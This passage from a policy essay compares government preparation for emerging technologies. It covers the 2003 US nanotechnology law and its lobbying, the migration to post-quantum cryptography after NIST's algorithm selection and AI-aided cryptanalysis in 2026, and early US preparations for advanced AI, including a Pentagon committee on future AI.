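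These provisions are only a small part of a contingency plan. Congress named some events it foresaw and assigned several bodies to study them, but it did not say which developments in AI or self-replication would require action, and it gave nobody new power to restrict anything. The clause on AI was also part of a programme run mainly for physicists, chemists and engineers. If computer scientists had built a dangerous AI system in 2006 without any new nanotechnology, the Act would not have applied.

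The Act's spending limits show its priorities more clearly. It authorised about $3.68 billion over four years:

| Agency | Authorised for 2005 to 2008 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $1,734 million | 47.1% |
| Department of Energy | $1,459 million | 39.7% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $307.2 million | 8.4% |
| NASA | $153.9 million | 4.2% |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $24.8 million | 0.7% |

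An authorisation sets a limit, and Congress decides each year how much an agency gets. The NSF and other agencies could also fund safety research, so the EPA's share does not measure all of it. But the EPA was the only regulator on the list, and for every dollar the Act authorised for it, the other four agencies combined were authorised about $148.

### How investors took part

The NanoBusiness Alliance was a trade association of about 250 start-ups, large companies, universities and investment firms. Space Daily's *House Approves Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), which reads like one of the Alliance's press releases, describes it as a leader of the campaign for the law. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, and Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, headed the Alliance's advisory board. According to a biography published by Edge, Jurvetson also co-chaired the Alliance and had led his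 firm's investments in nanotechnology companies. Mike Roco, a senior official of the government's nanotechnology initiative, sat on the advisory board too, so the lobby had a close connection to the programme it wanted Congress to expand.

Alan Marty, who ran nanotechnology investments for JP Morgan Partners, represented the Alliance at the House hearing in March 2003. He told the committee that his firm had invested in five nanotechnology companies, and he called the trillion-dollar forecast conservative. He explained that investors avoided start-ups that could make something in a laboratory but could not yet produce it reliably at a reasonable cost. He wanted public money to help these start-ups through that stage. If the government paid for this riskier work, firms like his would have more companies worth investing in.

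This testimony probably changed the bill. Honda told the House that a witness had reminded the committee to promote commercial use as well as basic research. He said the committee then adopted his amendment for a commercialisation plan using two existing grant programmes for small businesses. Honda did not name the witness, but commercialisation was Marty's main subject. The final Act kept the plan. Marty had been open about his firm's interests, and other witnesses also wanted to move research out of universities, so this looks like ordinary lobbying. Marty also supported research on social and environmental effects, though he wanted it to deal with "real science, not well-read science fiction".

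The third route was through the White House. In March 2001 President Bush made Floyd Kvamme co-chair of his council of science and technology advisers, PCAST. Kvamme was a partner at the venture-capital firm Kleiner Perkins and a director of seven technology companies. Dawson (2001) reported in *Bush Appoints Venture Capitalist as Technology Adviser* that Kvamme and his wife had given $243,000 to Republican candidates and committees for the 2000 elections. Goodwin's *Nature* article, *Bush appoints venture capitalist as technology adviser* (2001), added that Bush chose Kvamme before choosing a science adviser and did not consult scientific societies.

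The National Academy of Sciences had recommended an independent advisory board for nanotechnology. The administration preferred to use PCAST, citing cost. Wyden objected at a May 2003 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *S. 189, 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2006). He wanted scientists who knew the field "inside and out", as the government had for its information technology programme. But the Act let the president either establish a new panel or designate an existing one, and in 2004 Bush designated PCAST.

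PCAST consulted a group of nanotechnology specialists, which partly answered Wyden's objection. PCAST's first report, in 2005, concluded that the government was managing the initiative and spending its money well. There is no sign that Kvamme used the position to help his own investments, and Bush had appointed him before anyone proposed the Act. However, Kvamme invested in the kind of companies the programme was meant to create while helping to lead its main advisory body. Some investors now advise governments on AI from a similar position.

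### From "molecular manufacturing" to "molecular self-assembly"

In May 2003, the House debated the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2003), which would have required the National Academy of Sciences to study whether molecular manufacturing was possible. The final Act still required a feasibility study, but on a different subject.

| | House bill, May 2003 | Final Act, December 2003 |
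|---|---|---|
| Subject of the feasibility study | "molecular manufacturing" | "molecular self-assembly" |
| Questions | current technology, main barriers, existing research, feasibility and, if feasible, a likely date and a research agenda | feasibility only |
| Deadline | three years after the law passed | June 2005 |
| Separate safety study | self-replicating machines and the spread of molecular manufacturing | self-replicating machines, with no mention of molecular manufacturing |
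| Wording on AI | "nonhuman intelligence" | AI "which exceeds human capacity" |

In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine placing them, much as soap molecules form the film of a bubble. Scientists had already made structures this way many times, so there was little point in asking whether it was possible.

Supporters of Drexler blamed commercial interests for the change. Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to promote and prepare for molecular manufacturing, said "entrenched interests" had deleted the original study. The best evidence for this comes from Nathan Tinker, a lobbyist at the NanoBusiness Alliance. In an article by the journalist Howard Lovy, quoted by Rawstern (2003) in *Molecular Nanotechnology*, Tinker said the Alliance's leaders had complained about the study to the staff of Senator John McCain, who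 chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill. They told the staff that the government should concentrate on technologies likely to reach the market within about 15 years, which would give a better return on investment.

Mark Modzelewski, who ran the Alliance, dismissed talk of a "devious cabal" as fantasy. In an interview quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he said that neither serious scientists nor Congress had wanted to pursue Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". He acknowledged that everyone knew self-assembly was possible, and said the study would look at how far it could go. He said the study might also cover parts of molecular manufacturing, but he doubted it, "knowing the parties influencing the study".

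The two explanations are compatible, since many scientists did agree with Smalley and the Alliance also asked for the study to be removed. Tinker's account shows that the Alliance lobbied, but not that this caused the change. According to SpaceNews' *Technology could create $1 trillion global market*, House and Senate committees negotiated the final text together, so the House side must have accepted the new wording. Tinker said the Alliance had also objected to the reference to self-replicating machines, but that stayed in the Act, with an earlier deadline than the House had set.

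Congress had also heard from Drexler's side. Peterson described molecular manufacturing to the House Science Committee at a hearing on social effects, and James Von Ehr, whose company Zyvex had set out to build an assembler, spoke to the Senate committee. Businesses were therefore divided, but the Alliance represented far more of them.

### The 2006 review

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, published its review, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006, more than a year after the deadline. It found that self-assembly could make simple materials and devices but would probably not be enough to make complex products in large quantities.

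The review committee discussed molecular manufacturing even though Congress had removed the term. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what reactions such systems could perform, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make. It could not identify the best line of research, but it recommended funding scientists who could test parts of the theory by experiment.

This was a reasonable verdict on the dispute, since the committee neither endorsed Drexler's calculations nor adopted Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible. The change of wording therefore did less harm than Drexler's supporters had feared. But the committee did not give the estimated date or the research agenda that the House bill had requested. In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a research organisation, published their own roadmap, but the government did not start a large programme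 to follow it.

The review's discussion of responsible development dealt mainly with how nanomaterials affect health and the environment. The committee said there was too little evidence to assess the risk properly and called for more research. AI, which the Act had listed as a subject for the study, received no comparable programme of work. Even if the reviewers had taken up the question, the Act would not have required anyone to act on their answer.

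### Safety research and the EPA

The government reported spending $37.7 million on research into health and environmental risks in 2006, about 3 per cent of the initiative's budget. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked 119 of the projects and found that 22 were not mainly about risk.

Andrew Maynard, a physicist, and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research group he advised, counted only projects highly relevant to risk and arrived at about $13 million for the same year, or 1 per cent of the budget. Both figures can be right, because a study of how particles move through the body might help both a drug company and a toxicologist. But a government that wants to know whether a material is safe needs to fund studies designed to find out. Reported spending on risk research rose to about $90 million a year by 2010.

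The risks were real enough to justify this work. In 2008 a team that included Maynard injected the abdomens of mice with carbon nanotubes, which are tiny tubes of carbon atoms. Long, straight tubes caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. The experiment did not show that people would breathe in enough nanotubes to become ill. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

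The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 already gave the EPA some power to demand information from chemical companies, but the agency chose to ask for volunteers first. In January 2008 it launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which invited companies to report what they made and what they knew about the risks. A year later, 29 companies and trade groups had described 123 materials. The EPA estimated that it had no reports on 90 per cent of the nanomaterials probably on sale. Only four companies had agreed to the more demanding part of the scheme, which involved developing new safety data.

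Voluntary rules had worked better for gene splicing, where companies feared a harsh new law and had detailed NIH guidelines to follow. Makers of nanomaterials faced less pressure, and reporting a possible hazard could only draw attention to their products.

The EPA ended the voluntary scheme in 2009 and issued a compulsory reporting rule in January 2017, more than 13 years after Congress passed the Act. The rule requires companies to report once on certain nanomaterials, including how much they make, how they use them and any safety data they already have, but it does not require new tests. By then some of these materials had been on the market for well over a decade. Congress had given the EPA the power to issue such a rule in 1976, so the delay was not due to a lack of legal authority.

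### What became of the trillion-dollar market

Whether the market reached $1 trillion depends on which products are counted. Lux Research, a consultancy working with NSF funding, estimated that products containing nanotechnology earned more than $1 trillion worldwide in 2013, two years ahead of the forecast. Another firm, BCC Research, valued that year's market for nanotechnology products at about $23 billion.

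The estimates differ mainly in how much of a product's price they include. Suppose a car sells for $30,000 and has $50 worth of nanoscale coating. One method adds $30,000 to the nanotechnology market and the other adds $50. The problem was already visible at the March 2003 hearing, when a congressman questioned the forecast. Thomas Theis of IBM defended it by counting new materials and computer hardware, and he said the hardware was already a form of nanotechnology. The forecast could hardly be wrong when so much could be counted toward it, so it was a poor basis for deciding how much to spend.

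Nanotechnology has produced useful results, including the fatty particles that carry genetic material in some Covid-19 vaccines, though much of that research had other sponsors. Companies in existing industries use nanotechnology in their products, but it has not produced a separate industry comparable to computing or biotechnology.

The Act's funding authorisations ended in 2008, and Congress passed none of several later bills to renew them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. But much of the Act has no end date, and agencies have continued to fund the national programme's research from their annual budgets. The White House requested about $2.2 billion for 2025, which would bring the programme's total since 2001 to more than $45 billion.

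### Maynard's lessons for AI

Maynard later moved to Arizona State University and began to compare nanotechnology with AI. In 2023 he and Sean Dudley, a colleague there, argued in *Nature Nanotechnology* that AI developers should learn from how people had handled nanotechnology. In their account, scientists, companies, regulators, social scientists and campaigners began to discuss nanotechnology early in its development because they wanted to avoid another public backlash like the one against genetically modified food.

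Maynard and Dudley thought AI companies and governments were relying too heavily on technical experts and industry leaders. They recommended involving a wider range of people early, including those with experience of other new technologies, and taking public concerns seriously even when specialists considered them unlikely. They also warned that AI was moving much faster, which left less time for these discussions.

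The history gives this advice some support. Public discussion kept attention on particle safety when the official budget for it was small, and independent analysts exposed how little of the money went to risk research. But discussion did not get the EPA the information it needed, since most companies did not report it until they were required to. Nanotechnology also never produced an emergency that would have tested how it was governed. Slow progress in the more ambitious technology may explain its calm development as much as good governance does.

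Nanomaterials were also easier to regulate than advanced AI would be. Toxicologists can test nanotubes in mice, and the nanotubes will not change their behaviour when tested. A harmful material usually spreads through factories and shops, which gives officials time to restrict it. The self-replicating assembler would have been a closer comparison to advanced AI, but nobody has built one.

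## Quantum computers: replacing encryption before the machine that breaks it

The 2003 nanotechnology law asked only for a study of encryption. Serious preparations for quantum codebreaking began in 2015 and 2016, when two US agencies set out to replace much of the encryption that protects the internet. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that could break that encryption.

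An ordinary computer works with bits, each of which is 0 or 1, while a quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of both. This brings little benefit for most tasks, but it allows a far faster method for a few mathematical problems. The security of most online communication depends on two of those problems.

### What public-key encryption protects

Two people who want to exchange secret messages need a shared key, a long number used to scramble and unscramble the text. Public-key encryption lets strangers agree on one over an open line, a step cryptographers call key establishment. In a simple version, a bank publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. A customer's browser picks a new shared key and scrambles it with the public key, so that only the bank can read it.

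The same mathematics makes digital signatures possible. The bank signs a document with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Software updates and electronic passports rely on such signatures (LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp, *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition*, 2025).

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, works because multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but finding those two factors from 3,233 takes some searching. RSA-2048 uses a product about 617 digits long, and no published method would let an ordinary computer factor it in a useful time.

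In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a method by which a large quantum computer could do so. It turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, take a smaller number such as 7 and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four come round again. Half of four is two, so take 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. (Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another.)

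For a 617-digit number, the pattern is normally far too long for an ordinary computer to follow. A quantum computer can hold a vast number of powers in one combined state and make the wrong pattern lengths cancel out, so a measurement probably gives the information needed to find the right one. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main public-key family. The ciphers that then use the shared key are much harder for a quantum computer to break, and most of them can stay in use.

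Quantum computers threaten today's secrets even before one can break encryption, because an eavesdropper can record the key establishment and the encrypted messages now, store them, and recover the key years later. Security officials call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, says that adversaries are already doing it, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Someone forging a signature, by contrast, needs a working quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures.

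Estimates of when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption range from a few years to decades. In spring 2026 Google cut its estimate to about three years, according to ITPro's *A 'perfect storm'*. According to MeriTalk, the White House budget office thought in June that current encryption could become vulnerable within a decade. In a paper dated 23 November, researchers used AI to make the theoretical attack on RSA-2048 more efficient, which could bring the date closer.

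### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, gave planners a simple way to think about the timing. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, used three quantities, all in years:

- x is how long the data must stay secret
- y is how long it will take to move to new encryption
- z is how long it will be until a machine can break the old encryption.

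Until the move is complete, an organisation still sends some data under the old encryption. The last of this data goes out y years from now and must stay secret for another x years, so its secrecy has to last until x + y years from now. Anyone who has copied it can read it after z years. Some secrets are therefore exposed if

x + y > z

Suppose that in mid-2026 a ministry handles personnel files that must stay secret for ten years, so x = 10.

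| Migration finished | y | x + y | Safe only if the machine comes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| end of 2030 | 4.5 | 14.5 | end of 2040 |
| end of 2035 | 9.5 | 19.5 | end of 2045 |

If the machine arrives in mid-2033, z = 7 and the ministry has already lost some secrets, because x alone is larger than z. Even if it had replaced all its encryption overnight in 2026, files it had sent during the previous three years would become readable while they still needed to be secret. The next table shows what an eavesdropper who had copied everything could read.

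| File sent under old encryption in the middle of | Must stay secret until the middle of | Exposed by a machine in mid-2033? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2032 | no, the secrecy period is over |
| 2024 | 2034 | for the last year |
| 2026 | 2036 | for the last 3 years |
| 2030 | 2040 | for the last 7 years |
| 2032, if migration is unfinished | 2042 | for the last 9 years |
| 2034, if migration is unfinished | 2044 | for all 10 years |

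Finishing at the end of 2030 would protect the files in the last two rows, but the ministry can no longer protect the 2024 file.

The inequality is of limited use for choosing a date because nobody knows z. In 2015, Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026 and an even chance by 2031. As of 2026, no machine that can do this is publicly known, which was the likelier outcome under his estimate. The formula also uses a single lifetime for all of an organisation's data. A one-time password is worthless after a few minutes, so for that kind of data x is close to zero and the organisation only needs to finish replacing its encryption before the machine arrives.

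### How NIST chose the new algorithms

The NSA announced in 2015 that the government needed to move to quantum-resistant methods, usually called post-quantum cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for federal agencies, had to choose them. In April 2016 NIST published a report on the problem. Dustin Moody, a NIST mathematician, explained that it can take 10 to 20 years to get from a trusted algorithm to products on the market, so the work had to start at once.

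That December NIST asked cryptographers worldwide to submit algorithms by 30 November 2017. It accepted 69 as complete and published them for anyone to attack. It expected the evaluation to take three to five years, over several rounds. People commonly call this a competition, a term NIST's *Call for Proposals* rejects because candidates built on different mathematics might be impossible to rank and NIST wanted to end up with several algorithms.

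NIST had a particular reason to choose the new algorithms openly. In 2013 cryptographers feared that one of its standards contained a deliberately weakened algorithm, and NIST asked outside advisers to review how it developed standards. They recommended more openness and a clearer relationship with the NSA. If NIST had chosen the new algorithms in private, it would have had trouble persuading foreign governments and companies to use them.

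In July 2022 NIST selected four algorithms, and in August 2024 it published standards for three of them. ML-KEM handles key establishment and ML-DSA handles signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA also handles signatures but uses hash functions, which condense a message into a short fingerprint.

Outsiders broke some of the other candidates without any quantum computer:

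| Candidate | Purpose | Progress when broken | Attack on its smallest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | signatures | finalist, early 2022 | a weekend on a laptop |
| SIKE | key establishment | fourth round, summer 2022 | about an hour on one processor core |
| HAWK | signatures | third round of a later call, July 2026 | under four hours on a 96-core server |

Rainbow relied on systems of quadratic equations, and SIKE on maps between elliptic curves. Two Belgian cryptographers broke SIKE weeks after NIST had advanced it to the fourth round. HAWK relied on lattices. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how a researcher at the AI company found the flaw in HAWK while working with one of its Claude models. The attack code Anthropic released works only on the smallest version, and HAWK was still a candidate when the results came out, according to The Hacker News (2026).

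These failures are the best argument for the open process. If a government had picked SIKE in secret in 2017, it might have learned of the flaw only after installing SIKE everywhere, and a foreign intelligence service might have found it first. But public scrutiny has limits too. SIKE's underlying idea had been public for eleven years when the flaw was found, and cryptographers had thought well of it. An algorithm that has survived several years of attack is safer than an untested one, but nobody has proved that it will survive another ten.

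NIST also depended heavily on one kind of mathematics, since three of the four algorithms it chose in 2022 used structured lattices. That September, it opened another call for signature methods, partly to find alternatives. Nine of the 40 submissions remained in May 2026, according to *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization* (Smith, 2026). This follows Collingridge's advice to keep more than one technical option open.

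### Crypto-agility

NIST's 2016 report also recommended "crypto agility", the ability to switch quickly from one algorithm to another. Programmers have often written a particular algorithm directly into each application. Infosecurity Magazine explains that in an agile system, the application relies on a separate layer of software for encryption, and a central policy determines which algorithm that layer uses.

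If an agency had adopted SIKE in early 2022, an agile design would have let it change the policy that August and move every application to another algorithm within days. Without that design, its staff would have had to find and rewrite each application, probably starting without an agreed count of how many there were.

Agility is a low-regret measure because it helps equally if a quantum computer arrives or if a mathematician finds a flaw in one of the replacement algorithms. Organisations can also use a hybrid, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

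Neither measure protects already-copied messages that used only the old encryption. Agility is also much harder in hardware. Many devices check the signature on their built-in software with a method fixed at the factory, and the NSA warns that some of these devices may be impossible to update after purchase. New algorithms may also need more memory than an old device has. A system that still accepts its old algorithm can also be vulnerable to an attacker who tricks it into using that algorithm.

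### From the 2022 memorandum to the 2026 order

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 10 in May 2022, two months before NIST chose its first algorithms. The memorandum's goal was to remove as much of the quantum risk "as is feasible by 2035". Agencies had a year to list their vulnerable systems and, once NIST had issued standards, another year to plan the upgrades. In December 2022 Congress passed the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act, which required the White House budget office to report on progress and cost. LaMacchia and colleagues cite the office's 2024 estimate of $7.1 billion, which excluded national security systems, state governments and the private sector.

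President Trump brought some of the deadlines forward by executive order on 22 June 2026. The Federal Register (2026) numbers the order 14412, though the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) numbers it 14409. Agencies must move their most valuable and sensitive systems to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. Key establishment comes first because eavesdroppers can already copy encrypted data to decrypt later. Officials must also propose a rule that would require many government contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

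Two days later, a memorandum from the budget office gave agencies 120 days to write migration plans and kept 2035 as the date for everything else. On 27 October NIST finalised a road map to discourage the old public-key algorithms after 2030 and forbid them in its standards after 2035, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

The order contains more of a contingency plan than the nanotechnology law did. It required each agency to appoint a lead responsible for its migration. The president already has authority over federal agencies and can influence contractors through government purchasing. A pilot project at NIST is due by the end of 2027.

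The order sets fixed dates instead of a trigger, which is reasonable here because the harm begins before anyone demonstrates a codebreaking machine. If agencies waited for a demonstration, the secrets they had sent over the previous ten years would already be readable. Agencies might also never learn that such a machine existed, since a foreign government that had one would have good reason to hide it.

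Funding is a more serious gap, because the order applies only as far as Congress provides money. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* quotes Phil Stupak, a former White House cyber official, as saying the migration was "not going to happen" without funding from Congress.

The government is also helping to create the danger. On the same occasion, the White House issued a companion order to promote quantum technology and its commercial use, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *From Strategy to Implementation*. There is a case for doing so, since quantum computers may be valuable in chemistry and materials research. But each success would tend to reduce z, the time left before a quantum computer can break current encryption, so a government that funds quantum computing has more reason than most to fund the replacement of that encryption.

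### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem, but still faster than any fixed power of that size.

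A method like this can be a major advance in theory and useless in practice. To take invented figures, suppose an old attack on a problem of size n needs 2ⁿ steps and a new one needs 2 to the power of (log₂ n)³:

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁵¹² steps |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹⁷²⁸ steps |

The new attack does much better on the largest problem but far worse on the smallest. Anthropic's algorithm has the same drawback at the sizes NIST chose. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, found that it would need more computing power at those sizes than previously known attacks, which were already impractical. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the panel, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations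 (a 302-digit number) would fall well short of what the attack requires.

The panel advised organisations to continue the migration, because stopping would leave them on systems such as RSA, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. It also recommended hybrids and asked NIST to prioritise standards based on other mathematics. The result affects lattices with a regular internal structure, which designers use to make keys smaller and faster. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said unstructured lattices now looked more secure, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

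None of this guarantees that the standards will last. The panel accepted that its assessment could change if researchers improved the attack enough, and Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the underlying mathematics over the long term. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, said in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* that "it would be a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived unscathed, given how fast AI is advancing.

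Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had been more optimistic in July after the attack on HAWK. He argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument holds only if some mathematical problems remain too hard for AI to solve. It also gets weaker each year, as more organisations install algorithms that AI might break.

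### The discoveries that officials did not describe

Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted government and industry to upgrade faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed with that assessment, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*.

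The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up. They should list every use of vulnerable encryption, replace hardware where necessary, and isolate and monitor whatever they could not fix immediately. Under an existing NSA rule, new equipment for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

On 3 December NIST said it remained confident in its new standards after reviewing Anthropic's work. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms, less than six weeks after finalising the previous one. It gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Britain kept its own timetable, under which organisations should finish their highest-priority work by the start of 2031 and everything else by 2035.

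The undisclosed discoveries could matter more than the lattice papers. Mosca's z is usually the time until a quantum computer arrives, but the same arithmetic applies to any method of breaking the old encryption. If an AI company has found a better way to attack RSA on ordinary computers, z could be very short. If it has found a way to reduce the resources a future quantum attack needs, z might fall by a year or two. Officials have not said publicly which is closer to the truth.

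Secrecy may well be right here, since publishing an attack on a system in daily use would help criminals before anyone could replace the system. American physicists withheld their carbon measurement in 1940 for a similar reason. But secrecy also suspends the public testing that NIST's process depends on, and companies and most agencies have to trust a short statement instead. Hours before Anthropic released its papers, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with the company, OpenAI and several agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

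### The dispute over 2031

Ann Dunkin, the Department of Energy's chief information officer under Biden, told FedScoop in June that 2031 was "too late. Way too late." She thought a codebreaking machine might arrive before then, and expected that under the plan most federal systems would still be exposed when it did. Stupak, who also served under Biden, replied in effect that agencies could not go much faster. Manufacturers did not yet sell enough compatible equipment, and agencies often had to replace a whole system because they could not change its encryption separately.

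Stupak also pointed out that an early machine would probably be slow. If it took days to recover a single key, its owner would have to choose a few valuable targets, and most stored data would stay unread for years. This is a fair point about ordinary records, but messages from embassies and weapons laboratories would be among the first to be decrypted.

Earlier transitions support Stupak on feasibility. NIST found that they took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use. At that pace, the August 2024 standards would reach full use between 2034 and 2044. The order allows just over six years for key establishment in the most important systems. NIST admits that the deadlines "leave little margin", and in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that agencies had not prepared adequately or even identified all their vulnerable systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547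 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

Mosca's inequality supports Dunkin on the risk. If secrets must last ten years, a machine built in 2031 would expose data sent as early as 2021, before Biden signed his memorandum. A deadline set now would be too late to protect that data, but each year of delay would expose another year's data.

Both can therefore be right, and the order in which agencies upgrade their systems probably matters more than the final date. An agency that moves its longest-lived secrets in 2027 and its canteen bookings in 2035 would lose much less than one that moves everything in 2031. In its memorandum, the budget office asks for this kind of ranking, but agencies have to find their systems before they can rank them.

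### Advisers who sell the migration

Many of the people urging governments to hurry would profit if governments did. Mosca co-founded evolutionQ, which sells quantum-security products and advice, in the same year he published his paper on the inequality. LaMacchia works for a consultancy and Campagna for Amazon's cloud business, and in their paper they ask Congress to fund the transition fully. PQShield, which sells post-quantum hardware and software, helped to develop the standards. In ITPro's *Get started on post-quantum encryption, organizations warned*, its chief executive called the transition the most significant technological shift of the century. IBM researchers helped to design the algorithms behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and one of those researchers sat on the panel that judged how badly Anthropic had damaged the algorithms.

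These interests are mostly public, and disclosure is the minimum that governments usually ask of advisers. They are hard to avoid because few people understand the subject and many of the experts work for companies. The NCSC itself planned a scheme to connect organisations with consultancies that could help them migrate.

The NSA, NIST and the NCSC have nothing to sell and reached the same general advice, which offers some protection against bias. Other cryptographers can also repeat the calculations behind the panel's verdict on the lattice results. Advice about how fast to move deserves more suspicion. After the June order, an executive at the security firm Red Sift told Infosecurity Magazine that anyone with long-lived private data should plan for 2029 to 2031. That may be sensible, but customers who believe it will buy sooner. A ministry can check Mosca's arithmetic itself, but it has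 to get its value of z from someone else, and many of the people qualified to estimate it either build quantum computers or sell protection against them.

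## What governments have prepared for advanced AI

Governments have found it harder to decide what to prepare for with advanced AI than with quantum codebreaking. Officials know what a quantum codebreaking machine would do and which systems they need to replace, but advanced AI could cause harm in many more ways. In early December 2026, the United States, Britain, the European Union and China all had offices studying the most capable AI systems, and several had rules on reporting accidents. No government is known to have published a plan for advanced AI with all six parts of the drug-machine example: a foreseen event, a trigger, a responsible body, a legal power, resources and a rehearsal.

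### Early American plans and the first safety institutes

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report agreed with most industry experts that AI with a person's general abilities was at least decades away, and said that fears of superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. It still called for officials to watch for AI milestones at home and abroad, and asked companies to tell the government when a milestone was near. It did not say what officials should do once AI reached one.

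President Biden went further in an executive order of 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence, to require any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report its training plans, security measures and safety test results. Crossing the threshold triggered only this duty to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule on regular reporting. He could do this without Congress, whereas undoing Britain's embryo law would take an Act of Parliament.

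Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, usually by agreement with the developer. Neither the British nor the American government gave its institute the power to block a model's release. The American institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since changed its name again, because Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

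### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

The most explicit American preparation for advanced AI is a clause in the annual defence law of December 2025. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the Pentagon had to set up a committee by 1 April 2026 with four main tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence
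- forecast which technologies might lead to such systems
- assess what adversaries might do with them, and develop options for defence
- plan how commanders would keep control, including ways for people to override an AI system.

The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most other members are also very senior. It must meet at least every three months and submit a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. It closes at the end of 2027.

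Congress therefore named a foreseen event and a responsible committee, but it set no trigger and gave the committee no new power. It also provided no staff or budget, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in *The NDAA* (2026). They calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and they worry that its busy members will pass the work to subordinates with less authority. Roosevelt's uranium committee also met rarely and had no money of its own.

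As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the committee existed. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce it, so this is only weak evidence that it does not exist. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, for a briefing on the plans within 60 days.

The Pentagon's record with a similar task is discouraging. In 2022 it adopted a 64-step plan for using AI responsibly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 29 steps were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Only three of the ten posts in the responsible office were filled that February. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 and still had no charter saying how often it should meet.

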